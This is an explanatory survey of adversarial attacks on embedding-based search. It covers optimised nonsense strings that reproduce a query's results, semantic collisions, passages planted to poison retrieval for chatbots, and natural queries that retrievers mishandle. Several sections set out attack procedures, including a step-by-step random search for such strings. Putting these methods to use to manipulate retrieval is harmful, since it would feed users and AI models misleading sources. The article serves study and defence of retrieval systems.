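# Adversarial queries against embedding-based search

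## How embedding search works and where an attacker can act

Embedding-based search, also known as dense retrieval, finds documents by comparing lists of numbers instead of matching words. A trained neural network called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, known as its embedding or vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The system computes the query's vector and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to it. Ben-Tov and Sharif note in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) that search software such as Elasticsearch can work this way, as does the lookup step in many chatbots that consult sources before answering.

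Embedding search uses nearness to the query as a measure of relevance, but a document can be near a query without being relevant to it. An adversarial query exploits this to make a search system return the wrong documents, or return the attacker's chosen documents for a reason other than relevance. Attackers can also plant documents that lie near queries they do not answer.

### From a query to a ranked list

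In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues built a system whose layout later retrievers have largely kept. Before any search, they split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and used BERT, an early language model, to encode each passage as a vector of 768 numbers. They stored the vectors in FAISS, an open-source library for nearest-neighbour lookup. When a question arrives, a second BERT network encodes it and FAISS returns the k passages with the closest vectors, where k is usually between 20 and 100.

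The system encodes the query and the passage separately and compares them only at the end. A network that processed both together could capture more of how they relate, but it would have to run 21 million times for every query.

Encoders have since grown larger. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that retrievers built on large language models now lead the main benchmarks. Searches of very large collections often use approximate lookup, which is faster but a little less accurate.

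The older method, BM25, compares words. For each query word t that occurs in the document it adds

IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · ℓ/ℓ̄))

where IDF(t) is large for rare words, f counts how often t occurs in the document, ℓ is the document's length and ℓ̄ the average length in the collection. The constant k₁ sets how soon repetitions stop adding to the score, and b sets how much the formula marks down long documents. BM25 fails where the wording differs. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage answers with the word "villain". A dense retriever has a better chance of connecting the two.

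Some systems run both methods and combine the results. Karpukhin and colleagues took the top 2,000 passages from each and ranked the combined set by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dense score. The benefit depended on the questions. On SQuAD, whose question writers had the passage in front of them and so reused its words, the combination put an answer among the first 20 passages for 71.5% of questions, against 68.8% for BM25 alone and 63.2% for dense retrieval alone. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, dense retrieval alone reached 78.4%, and adding BM25 lowered that to 76.6%.

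Many systems then rerank the short list from the first stage with a slower network, typically a "cross-encoder", which takes the query and one candidate as a single input. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the score of any search model as f(q, d) = g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d)). Here ψ extracts features from the query alone, φ from the document alone and η from the pair, and g combines them. Dense retrieval usually has no η, which the reranker adds. Late-interaction models such as ColBERT are between the two, using a vector for every word or word fragment instead of one for the whole text.

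The missing η matters for security. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) made meaningless strings whose vectors imitate the vector of a real query. The strings retrieved the real query's top result much less often under late interaction, and less often still after a cross-encoder reordered the candidates. But a reranker cannot restore a document that the first stage left out, so it should help more when an attack brings in wrong documents than when it keeps right ones out.

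### Three documents in two dimensions

Most dense retrievers measure nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the query "does vitamin D prevent fractures?" has the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5, and the collection holds three documents.

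| Document | Relevant? | Vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a trial of vitamin D and fractures | yes | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| B: an article on vitamin D in milk | no | (10, 0) | 40 | 0.80 |
| C: a report on cholecalciferol and broken hips | yes | (0, 5) | 15 | 0.60 |

For document A, the dot product is 4·3 + 3·4 = 24 and the product of the vector lengths is 5·5 = 25, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Ranking by cosine similarity gives the order A, B, C. Document C answers the query as well as A does, but it uses the chemical name of vitamin D3, and this imaginary model places it far from the query.

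Recall@k is the share of relevant documents found among the first k results. There are two relevant documents, so recall@1 is 1/2, recall@2 is still 1/2 because B takes second place, and recall@3 is 1. Karpukhin and colleagues used a more lenient measure, top-k accuracy, which counts a question as a success if any of the first k passages contains the answer.

Some models skip the division and rank by the dot product. In the example, this puts B first only because its vector is long, and recall@1 falls to zero. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine retrievers with planted passages and found the dot-product models more vulnerable than the cosine ones. One plausible reason is that an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer, as well as by changing its angle to the query.

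### Contrastive training

An embedding model learns where to put texts from pairs of a query and a passage that answers it. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes the query away from other passages, the negatives. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, minimised the loss

L = −log [ exp(τ · cos(q, p⁺)) / Σᵢ exp(τ · cos(q, pᵢ)) ]

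where p⁺ is the right passage and the sum runs over p⁺ and all the negatives. The factor τ, which they set to 20, magnifies small differences. With A as the right passage and B as the only negative, the loss is 0.04 and training has little left to do. With τ = 1 the same two cosines give 0.62, and training would go on moving vectors that are already in the right order.

The negatives are mostly passages that belong to other queries in the same training batch. Developers often add "hard" negatives, passages that BM25 ranks high but that don't answer the query. According to *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022), negatives from the batch teach a model to tell topics apart, and hard negatives teach it finer distinctions within a topic.

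All of these negatives are real passages. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as the average loss over the training data. Because that data consists of real queries and real passages, the objective doesn't penalize the network for where it places a line of punctuation. The network will still give that line a vector, and nothing in training keeps it away from the query vectors.

Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with relevant passages and up to 100 million strings of random lower-case letters and spaces, then counted the queries for which a random string outranked the relevant passage. With BM25 this never happened, since random letters rarely spell the words of a query. With their 768-dimensional model, it happened for 8.5% of queries after training without hard negatives and 7.0% after training with them. Hard negatives helped the same model much more on real text, raising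 its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the relevant passage, times 100) from 17.3 to 28.6 on the full collection of 8.8 million passages.

They did not test this explanation directly by training a model with random strings among the negatives. They also suggest crowding as an explanation, since the vectors fill only a small part of the space and a nonsense string's vector therefore tends to be close to another vector.

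In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) found that with newer models a single random string almost never outscores relevant text. Gupta also optimised strings by changing one character at a time and keeping each change that raised the string's similarity to a query, without using any of the query's own words. In 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and retriever, the optimised strings scored higher on average than the best passage that human judges had marked relevant.

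### Changing the query, changing the collection

An attacker can act on the query or on the collection. In the vitamin D example, someone could reword the query so that its vector becomes (5, 0). The cosines would then be 0.60 for A, 1.00 for B and 0 for C, so B, the irrelevant article, would come first. A meaningless string might also happen to have the vector (7, 5). Its cosines would be 0.95, 0.81 and 0.58, so it would return the same list in the same order as the real question. An attacker could instead leave the query alone and add a document D with the vector (8, 6) to the collection. This vector points in the same direction as the query's, so D would score 1.00 and rank first.

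These moves serve different aims:

- Hiding a relevant document, as the reworded query does to A. Planted texts can do it too, by filling the top of the list.
- Promoting a chosen document. Ben-Tov and Sharif require two things of a planted passage, that it ranks high for the targeted queries and that it still carries the attacker's message. Their attackers add very few passages, for example one for every 100,000 already there.
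- Reproducing another query's results. Gupta and colleagues optimise a string only to match the vector of a real query. Their program never sees the collection and does not know what the real query would retrieve.

A crafted query changes the results of the person who sends it, while a planted document can reach everyone whose query falls near it. Reaching that many people can be profitable, as the long history of search-engine spam shows, which is probably why the security literature is mostly about documents. Liu and colleagues define adversarial robustness as stable performance after someone adds adversarial documents to the test collection, a definition that excludes crafted queries.

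### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which estimates how each possible word swap would change the similarity. The attacker can then try the most promising swaps first. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. These terms are not used consistently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey of attacks on image models, uses "gray-box" for attackers who can query the target model and "black-box" only for those who must work on a substitute.

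For search, what the outputs contain matters more than the label. Some services return the vectors themselves, and others only a list of results.

An attacker who can see the vectors but not the weights loses surprisingly little. Gupta and colleagues tried 50,000 random replacements per query, without gradients, and kept those that brought the vector closer to the target. In their tests, this generally did better than a matched method that used gradients. They ran the encoders on their own hardware. An interface that returns vectors would also work in principle, though making 50,000 calls for one string is expensive and conspicuous. Finding the strings in *NONSENSE* required even less access, only a similarity score for each attempt.

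An attacker who sees only the search results has much less to work with. They have to optimise against another model and hope that the input transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) found in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* that passages optimised by gradient against one retriever did poorly against others. The strings of Gupta and colleagues also transferred badly. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about sending the target many queries, collecting the ranked lists and training an imitation of the target on them. These findings are compatible, since a model trained to copy the target should resemble it more than an unrelated model does.

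Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the assumption of white-box access on the grounds that seven of the ten best retrievers at the time were open source and that real products run such models unchanged. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that security should not rest on keeping a system secret. That principle is a good reason to test a system against attackers with white-box access, but the assumption fits real attackers only when the model is public. Gupta and colleagues list dependence on the exact encoder as the main limitation of their method.

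Unlike someone who crafts a query, someone who plants documents must also guess what people will type. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider attackers who know the exact queries, attackers who know only the subject and have a few sample queries, and attackers who know almost nothing. They focus on the second case, because someone spreading falsehoods about a politician cares about searches for that politician.

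### Two meanings of "adversarial query"

The term "adversarial query" covers two things that call for different tests. One is a string that a person or a program has optimised against a particular model. It is often gibberish, although the optimisation can be constrained to keep the text readable. The other is a sensible question that a tester selects because models get it wrong. "Does cholecalciferol stop hips from breaking?" would qualify if a model failed to connect it with trials of vitamin D. This second kind involves no attacker, and a real user, such as a doctor, may ask the same question.

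Scoring also differs. An evaluator can score a string that imitates a real query by comparing its results with the real query's results. For a sensible question, people must first determine which documents answer it, and they may disagree.

Gains against deliberate attacks do not reliably carry over to ordinary questions. Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of unintended variation in queries separately from those of malicious attacks on the collection. Retrievers built on large language models withstood misspellings and passages planted in white-box attacks better than older encoders did, but replacing a query's words with synonyms still degraded their results.

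## Meaningless strings that retrieve what a real query retrieves

### Semantic collisions

A semantic collision is a pair of texts with unrelated meanings that a model scores as similar. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) describes it as the inverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the model's output while keeping the input's meaning.

Their method needs the model's weights, and it has to get round the fact that words are discrete. Nobody can move "vitamin" a hundredth of the way towards "fracture" and see whether the score improves. Song and colleagues therefore let each position in the string hold a blend of every word in the vocabulary. The weights of the blend at position t are

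č_t = softmax(z_t / τ)

where z_t is a list of adjustable numbers, one per word, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on one word. The model reads the blend as a weighted average of word vectors, so the gradient now shows how to adjust every number to raise the similarity to the query. The program then goes through the positions from left to right, tries the most heavily weighted real words at each one, and keeps the combinations that score best. It softens the resulting string back into blends and repeats the process until the score stops rising.

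To stop the program from repeating the query, Song and colleagues banned the query's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to it. Even so, one collision for a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer contains the word "marijuana".

Song and colleagues' best-known result is that a collision can move an irrelevant document from rank 1000 to the top 3. They attacked Birch, a search system in which a keyword method fetches 1,000 news articles and a BERT network rescores them. BERT read the query together with each sentence of an article, so this was an attack on a reranker, not on embedding search. For each of 50 topics, they inserted a collision into each of several irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1000. The median article rose only to about rank 10, and 49.9% of the articles reached the top 10. The collision could also help an article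 only if the keyword stage fetched it. Still, the result is a warning that rerankers are vulnerable to strings optimised against them.

Another of their experiments is much closer to dense retrieval. A chat model encoded a conversation and the candidate replies separately, then ranked the replies by dot product. The collision ranked first in 99.8% of conversations, or 86.0% when a language model helped choose the words to make the string read more naturally. In one case, the top-ranked reply to someone who had trained as a vet began "buy vlagra in canadian pharmacy". Collisions made without the language model scored 23.79 on average, compared with 17.14 for the correct replies. Part of that difference may come from longer vectors, which can increase the dot product.

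In all these experiments, the crafted text is in the documents being searched. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum had already crafted queries for image search in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019). They altered a photograph of a flower until it retrieved almost the same pictures as a photograph of a landmark, so that users could search without revealing what they were looking for.

### Changing one symbol at a time

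Gupta and colleagues do the same for text, with a simpler search. They call their strings Embedding-Optimized Noise. Each string consists of 64 symbols with spaces between them, and each symbol is one or two visible characters, such as "7", "&" or "lk". There are fewer than 900 symbols to choose from, and the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into units before the network reads it, must treat each one as a single unit. The search runs as follows:

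1. Encode the real query, and start the string as 64 colons.
2. Pick a position at random and replace its symbol with a random one from the list.
3. Encode the new string. If its cosine with the real query has gone up, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
4. Go back to step 2, until there have been 50,000 attempts.

The vitamin D query from the earlier example had the vector (4, 3). Suppose the row of colons has the vector (1, 0), so its cosine with the query is 0.80. The first replacement moves it to (5, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.90, so the search keeps the change. The second moves it to (1, 3), which lowers the cosine to 0.82, so the search undoes it. The third moves it to (7, 5), the vector of the meaningless string that matched the question's ranking in the earlier example, and raises the cosine above 0.999.

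Gupta and colleagues search for the string without using the document collection, and they fix it before running it against one. Any agreement between the string's results and the real query's results must therefore come from the similarity of the two query vectors, whereas an attack that promotes a chosen document might succeed because of some peculiarity of that document.

Anyone who can run the model can generate these strings quickly. On one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre graphics chip, generating strings for 500 queries took between 40 and 128 minutes depending on the model, or roughly 5 to 15 seconds each. The choice of starting string also has little effect. With BGE-base, an open embedding model, five different starting strings led to nearly the same success rate.

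The random search beat a gradient method, as mentioned earlier, but this is only weak evidence that gradients are useless here. The gradient method was a form of HotFlip, which picks each swap using a linear estimate of its effect, and Song and colleagues' blending method had already beaten HotFlip on every task they tried.

### How often the results survive

SciFact is a test set of scientific claims paired with relevant abstracts. With BGE-base, the top result for the real claim was also the top result for the optimised string for 53.0% of claims, and it was among the string's top five for 80.2% (95% confidence interval 75.8% to 84.3%). Gupta and colleagues compared the optimised strings with two controls that use the same symbols.

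| String (SciFact, BGE-base) | Mean cosine with the real claim | Top result stays first | Top result in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.826 | 53.0% | 80.2% |
| Optimised, then shuffled | 0.643 | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| Random | 0.466 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The random strings rule out the explanation that the model sends all gibberish to the same few abstracts and that these happen to be popular answers. The shuffled strings contain the same symbols as the optimised ones, so most of the effect depends on the order of the symbols.

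This measure counts agreement with the real query, whether or not the real query got a good result. According to the benchmark's labels, BGE-base ranked a relevant abstract first for 60.0% of the real claims and 41.4% of the strings. Searching with the string instead of the claim is therefore considerably less accurate, but far more accurate than one would expect from 64 fragments of text.

On NFCorpus, which pairs questions about health and nutrition with medical documents, the real query's top result stayed first only 30.3% of the time and in the first five 56.1% of the time. These rates are much lower than on SciFact, partly because the measure gives a string no credit for returning a different document that answers the question equally well. NFCorpus seems to contain near-duplicates, since two documents in one printed result list have the same title. The two test sets are closer when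 measured by relevance, with the strings finding a relevant first result about 73% as often as the real queries did on NFCorpus and 69% as often on SciFact.

CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, is easier because the model only has to pick the right intent from a fixed list. The top choice stayed first for 89.1% of requests and in the top five for 99.2%. The intents are few and mostly far apart, so a string's embedding can be some distance from the query's and still be closest to the same intent.

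The effect also appears outside fixed text collections. In LongMemEval, a test of memory for chat assistants, each question has its own collection of about 460 to 490 records of past conversation. BGE-base strings retrieved the same top record as the real question for 62.2% of questions. For image search, Gupta and colleagues started from a blank white picture and changed one colour value at a time. The resulting noise retrieved the same top photograph as the real query for 37.3% of queries from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when they used the image model DINOv3.

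Larger models were no more resistant. On SciFact, 60.3% of the strings retrieved the same top result as the real query with the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 67.7% did with the 8-billion-parameter version.

The optimised strings can also be nearer to the query than any real document. With BGE-base on SciFact, their cosine similarity with the claim averages 0.826, while the median score of the top abstract is 0.787. If someone planted such a string in the collection, it would probably often rank first. When Gupta tested this in *NONSENSE* with strings built for the purpose, the median planted string ranked first in the whole collection in 28 of 35 combinations of dataset and retriever.

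### Are the strings really meaningless?

The strings are meaningless to a reader, but they may still carry traces of the query's words. For the NFCorpus question "Is Milk and Mucus a Myth?", Gupta and colleagues optimised a string that contains the neighbouring symbols "mu lk" and, a little earlier, "yo lk". Their program rejects any string that contains a query word of three or more letters, but this rule has no effect in the default setting, where such a word cannot appear because every symbol has at most two characters and a space on either side.

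Wider symbols worked much better. On SciFact with BGE-base, strings of single characters kept the top result first for only 15.7% of claims, compared with 47.0% for two-character symbols and 63.3% for three-character symbols. Wider symbols can spell more of a word, and many three-letter units are themselves words or abbreviations. The harm from shuffling also fits this explanation, because shuffling separates neighbouring fragments.

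The same results could also arise because wider symbols give the search more varied vectors, and order could matter because these networks are sensitive to order in general. Repeating the search with every fragment of the query's words banned would help distinguish the two explanations. I suspect both contribute, but the published controls cannot confirm that.

### When a ranking has to survive

If two query vectors are close enough, they will rank a given pair of documents in the same order.

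Let Q be the vector of the real query and Q\* the vector of the string, and let A and B be the vectors of two documents, all with length 1. Write c for the cosine Q · Q\*. Suppose the real query scores A above B by a gap of m, so that m = Q · (A − B). For the string, the gap becomes

Q\* · (A − B) = m − (Q − Q\*) · (A − B)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The subtracted term is therefore at most ‖Q − Q\*‖ · ‖A − B‖. The first of these lengths depends only on the cosine:

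‖Q − Q\*‖² = Q · Q − 2 Q · Q\* + Q\* · Q\* = 2 − 2c

So document A is certain to stay ahead of document B whenever

m > √(2 − 2c) · ‖A − B‖

Gupta and colleagues give a looser condition. They note that each score can change by at most √(2 − 2c), so the order cannot change if the gap between the scores exceeds twice that amount. The two conditions agree only when the documents point in opposite directions, which puts them a distance of 2 apart. Documents that could rank first are usually similar to each other, which makes the condition that uses their distance much easier to meet.

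The condition is still far from being met. For BGE-base on SciFact, c is 0.826 and √(2 − 2c) is 0.59, so the gap between two abstracts' scores has to be more than 59% of the distance between them. If the two abstracts have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, a figure chosen for illustration, the distance between them is √0.6, or 0.775, and the gap has to exceed 0.457. The median top abstract scores 0.787, so the guarantee would apply only if the runner-up scored below 0.33, which is lower than the 0.466 that random strings of symbols average with the same claims. In the looser version, the runner-up would need a score below −0.39.

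The gaps between the top scores in real searches are small. Gupta and colleagues report the full scores for three ordinary searches, and the first result leads the second by 0.025, 0.110 and 0.135. Even for the largest of these gaps, with documents as far apart as in the example, the string would need a cosine above 0.985 with the query. They illustrate their theorem with a cosine of 0.99 and two documents that score 0.90 and 0.50, but the highest average cosine in any of their experiments is 0.93.

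### Why rankings survive without the guarantee

Gupta and colleagues argue that the string changes the documents' scores only a little, so their original order often survives. As evidence, they compare the top document's scores under the real query and the string. On SciFact with BGE-base, the string gave that abstract a lower score than the real claim did in 77.4% of cases, and the abstract still came first in 56.1% of them. When the string raised its score, the abstract came first only 42.4% of the time. The strings evidently don't work by raising the score of the document that ranks first for the real query.

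This is a convincing description of what happens, but the inequality cannot be the reason why the changes are so small. In the cases where the top abstract's score fell, the median fall was 0.035, while the inequality would have allowed 0.59, about seventeen times as much. The paper also points out that no cosine below 1 can protect the top result in every possible collection.

A better explanation starts by splitting the string's vector into a part along the real query and a remainder:

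Q\* = c · Q + √(1 − c²) · U

where U has length 1 and is at right angles to Q. The gap between two documents then becomes

Q\* · (A − B) = c · m + √(1 − c²) · U · (A − B)

The first term multiplies every gap by 0.826, which doesn't change the ranking, so only the second term can swap two documents. A guarantee has to allow for the worst case, in which U points as directly as possible from A towards B. But BGE-base has 768 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any other. Its dot product with a fixed unit vector is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. For the two abstracts in the example, a random U would change the gap by about 0.016.

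On this account, a lead of 0.135 shrinks to about 0.11 and is safe against any single competing document. A lead of 0.025 shrinks to about 0.021, which a typical change would nearly erase, and a top document usually has several close competitors. The top result should therefore usually stay near the top but lose first place fairly often, which is roughly what happened.

However, U is not random. If only the part of the string's vector along the query contributed, the top abstract's score would fall from 0.787 to about 0.65, but the median under the strings is 0.761. (This comparison is rough because it mixes an average cosine with median scores.) The remaining 0.11 must come from U, and a random U would add only about 0.02, so U points partly towards the top abstract. Part of this alignment probably comes from a direction that all of this model's vectors share, since even random strings score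 0.466. A shared direction raises every abstract's score by about the same amount and does not affect the order. The rest could mean that the string's vector is close to texts on the right subject, perhaps because of the word fragments in the string. Checking this would require the changes in the rival documents' scores, but the published averages cover only the top document.

Whatever the mechanism, small increases in cosine within a single model come with large increases in how often the top result stays first. After 2,000 attempts, the BGE-base strings had an average cosine of 0.756 with the SciFact claims and kept the top result first for 26.7% of them. After 10,000 attempts the figures were 0.801 and 42.6%, and after 50,000 they were 0.826 and 53.0%. Between 2,000 and 50,000 attempts, √(2 − 2c) fell only from 0.70 to 0.59.

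### Cosines from different models

This relationship does not hold across models. Gupta and colleagues ran the same search on SciFact against seven models, building new strings for each.

| Model | Mean cosine with the real claim | Top result stays first | Top result in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-large | 0.906 | 27.7% | 50.3% |
| E5-large-v2 | 0.887 | 41.0% | 63.7% |
| BGE-base | 0.826 | 53.0% | 80.2% |
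| BGE-M3 | 0.736 | 44.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.720 | 60.3% | 85.6% |
| Jina v5 Nano | 0.718 | 63.8% | 88.7% |
| Contriever | 0.665 | 30.7% | 55.0% |

The model with the highest cosine preserves the fewest results. Qwen3 preserves more results at a cosine of 0.720 than BGE-base does at 0.826, even though a lower cosine gives a weaker geometric guarantee. GTE-large may be a special case, since it put a relevant abstract first for only 19.0% of the real claims, and the set-up may not have suited it. But even without GTE-large, models with a higher cosine do not consistently preserve more results.

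Models differ in how much of the cosine scale they use. A random string has an average cosine with a SciFact claim of 0.466 for BGE-base, 0.196 for Qwen3 and 0.125 for Jina. One crude correction is to measure the optimised string's gain over this baseline as a share of the gain needed to reach 1. That share is similar for all three models, at 67% for BGE-base, 65% for Qwen3 and 68% for Jina, so the large differences in raw cosine mostly reflect where each model places unrelated text.

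After the correction, the three models' preservation rates still range from 53.0% to 63.8%. Those rates also depend on how close together each model embeds the competing abstracts, which the cosine between a string and a claim does not measure.

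## Readable queries that embedding models get wrong

Unlike the strings in the previous section, the questions in this one are clear to any reader, but the model gives them vectors that lie nearer to the wrong documents than to the right ones. In some cases the model has learned a poor way of turning such questions into vectors, and better training might fix that. In others, no single vector could return the right documents.

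### Negation and exclusion

A search for "fracture trials in patients without diabetes" contains "diabetes", so it tends to return the trials the searcher wants to exclude. *NevIR* (2023) tested search models on documents that share most of their words but differ in a negation. Most models ranked them no better than chance, and first-stage retrievers ignored the negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with newer models and added ExcluIR, a set of queries that specify something to exclude. Only cross-encoders and language models that reorder a whole list of candidates did reasonably well on both tests.

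These are all rerankers, and a reranker has a good chance of handling negation correctly because the first stage usually retrieves the documents on both sides of the negation. Even so, *NevIR* describes cross-encoders as necessary but not sufficient for this.

A single vector can express an exclusion. Suppose the first coordinate stands for diabetes and the second for fractures, so a fracture trial in diabetic patients has the vector (1, 1) and one in other patients has (0, 1). For the query "fractures without diabetes", a model that ignores "without" produces the vector (1, 1), which has a cosine of 1.00 with the unwanted trial and 0.71 with the wanted one. A model that subtracts diabetes produces (−1, 1), and the cosines become 0 and 0.71. The model only has to learn to subtract, and *NevIR* accordingly recommends including negation in the training data.

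Old search logs may not contain enough queries with negation to train a model on. *NevIR* says that most people avoid negation in web searches, but doesn't measure this. They may rarely need it, or they may have learned that it doesn't work.

### A small change that reverses the meaning

"Does aspirin interfere with ibuprofen?" and "Does ibuprofen interfere with aspirin?" contain the same words, so BM25 gives each document the same score for both. An embedding model takes word order into account and could tell the questions apart, but using negatives from the training batch does little to train it to distinguish two questions on the same topic.

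Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, systematically tested whether embedding models detect small changes in meaning. They took pairs of German and French news sentences that were translations of each other and had a language model write distractors that were close to the correct translation in wording but different in meaning. The embedding model had to rank the real translation first. Models differed in which kinds of change they detected. Those trained for retrieval did better when the text was translated into English first, while those trained to match translations did best working directly between German and French. Some of the errors therefore come from the language pair, so the test is only indirect evidence about search in one language.

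### Several conditions at once

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) covers eight kinds of search in which a query has several parts. The queries include patient histories to match with clinical trials, half-remembered film plots and legal questions tied to one American state. No model averaged above 0.346 on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the first ten results. The best average recall@100 was 0.587, so on average about two fifths of the relevant documents were missing from the first hundred results.

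The task on which the best result was lowest looks the simplest. Its queries average 47 characters and combine categories with "and", "or" and "not", as in "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films". Killingback and Zamani explain that many documents match some of the words but meet only part of the condition.

A simpler query shows why this is hard for one vector. Suppose a model makes a film's vector by adding a vector for its country and a vector for its genre, and someone searches for "German spy films or French war films". The vectors of a German spy film and a French war film add up to German + spy + French + war. The vectors of a German war film and a French spy film, which are both irrelevant, have the same sum. The two pairs therefore have the same total dot product with any query vector, so the relevant films cannot both score higher than both irrelevant ones.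 A model can avoid this by representing combinations, for example with a coordinate for German spy films, but it would need to do this for every combination people might search for.

Rewriting the queries with a language model helped the weaker retrievers but made the strongest one worse on every measure. Awkward phrasing is therefore probably not the main problem.

### Spelling, synonyms and paraphrase

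Rewording a query without changing its meaning can also make the search results worse. Li and colleagues found that the effect of paraphrasing varied between datasets and was worst where queries were short, perhaps because a short query has few other words to limit the change in its vector.

Larger Qwen3 models were generally less affected by surface changes. Across models, the average cosine between pairs of vectors was the clearest indicator of how much these changes would hurt performance. However, training a model to spread its vectors more evenly did not consistently help.

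### Short documents, early sentences and exact names

A query can also fail because of where and how a document states the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, isolated several such effects with 250 questions per test, built from a dataset that marks which sentence of a Wikipedia article states which fact. For each question they made two versions of a document that both contained the answer and differed in one respect. The models consistently gave the higher score to:

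- the answer sentence alone, over the same sentence followed by the rest of the article;
- a document with the answer at the start, over one with the answer at the end;
- a document that spelled a name as the query did, such as "Seyhun", over one that had "Houshang Seyhoun";
- a document that repeated the name in the query, though this effect was weaker.

Fayyaz and colleagues measured these preferences with t-statistics, which show how consistent a score difference is but not how many places a document would drop in a real ranking.

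A further test combined these effects in pairs of documents. One document repeated the name from the query but never gave the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, with four sentences from an unrelated article before it and the same four after it. Six embedding models based on older encoders scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a larger model trained for reasoning, did so in 8.0% of pairs, and the late-interaction model ColBERT in 7.6%.

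This test is severe because eight ninths of the document with the answer concerns something else, and few real documents are like that. But the cause, dilution, also affects ordinary long documents. Suppose a model simply averaged the vectors of a document's sentences, and one sentence matched the query exactly, with both at (1, 0). Alone, that sentence would have a cosine of 1.00 with the query. Adding one unrelated sentence at (0, 1) would lower the document's cosine to 0.71, and adding eight would lower it to 0.12. A short document that only mentions the right name could easily score higher. Real encoders do more than average, but most still have to compress the whole text into one vector.

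These effects also change chatbots' answers. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the document that lacked the real one, the retrievers ranked that document higher in every pair. Two GPT-4o models answered less accurately when given these documents than when given none.

### Relevance that no wording signals

The queries so far share at least a subject with the documents they should find. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) studies "oblique" queries, where relevance depends on something the document shows but doesn't state. One query asks for tweets that implicitly link rising energy costs to a war and to blocked shipping. A relevant tweet complains that pet food has gone up and asks whether it is coming through the Strait of Hormuz. A news post about Hormuz and inflation has far more in common with the query, but it isn't relevant because it states the link openly.

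The benchmark has five tasks. Besides the tweets, they involve finding chatbot conversations that show a given kind of error, mathematics problems that need the same technique, texts by the same author on different subjects, and a passage from a congressional hearing that someone only vaguely remembers.

Tchuindjo and colleagues compared ordinary search with recognition. For the recognition test, they gathered about 300 top results from three embedding models, added any missing relevant documents, shuffled the pool and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, rank it. They also tested a search agent, in which GPT-5.2 wrote new queries over four rounds and read the results. The table shows nDCG@10 scores.

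| Task | Best embedding model | Search agent | GPT-5.2, shown the relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied stance in tweets | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.436 |
| Errors in chatbot conversations | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.431 |
| Shared mathematical technique | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.329 |
| Same author | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.515 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.913 |

GPT-5.2 often recognises the right documents when it is given them, but the retrievers rarely find them. Google's Gemini-Embedding-2 was the best embedding model on every task, yet on the hearings its first 100 results contained the right passage for only 12.6% of queries.

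The comparison favours GPT-5.2 in two ways. First, it ranked a few hundred documents that were certain to include the relevant ones, whereas the retrievers searched whole collections of up to half a million. However, when Tchuindjo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini-Embedding-2 pools of the same size on three tasks, GPT-5.2 stayed far ahead as the pools grew. Second, models from the GPT-5 family helped decide which tweets, conversations and problems were relevant, so GPT-5.2's agreement with those labels may partly reflect similarities between the models. The last two tasks are better evidence because the author of a text and the source of a remembered passage are known facts, and the gap is large on those tasks too.

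To serve oblique queries, a document's vector would need to record its irony, its proof technique or its author's habits along with its subject, before anyone asks about them. An expensive alternative is to have a language model read each document once and record one chosen property, as was done with tweets and conversations to build the benchmark. That works when the search system's designer knows in advance which property people will ask about.

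### How many result lists one vector can produce

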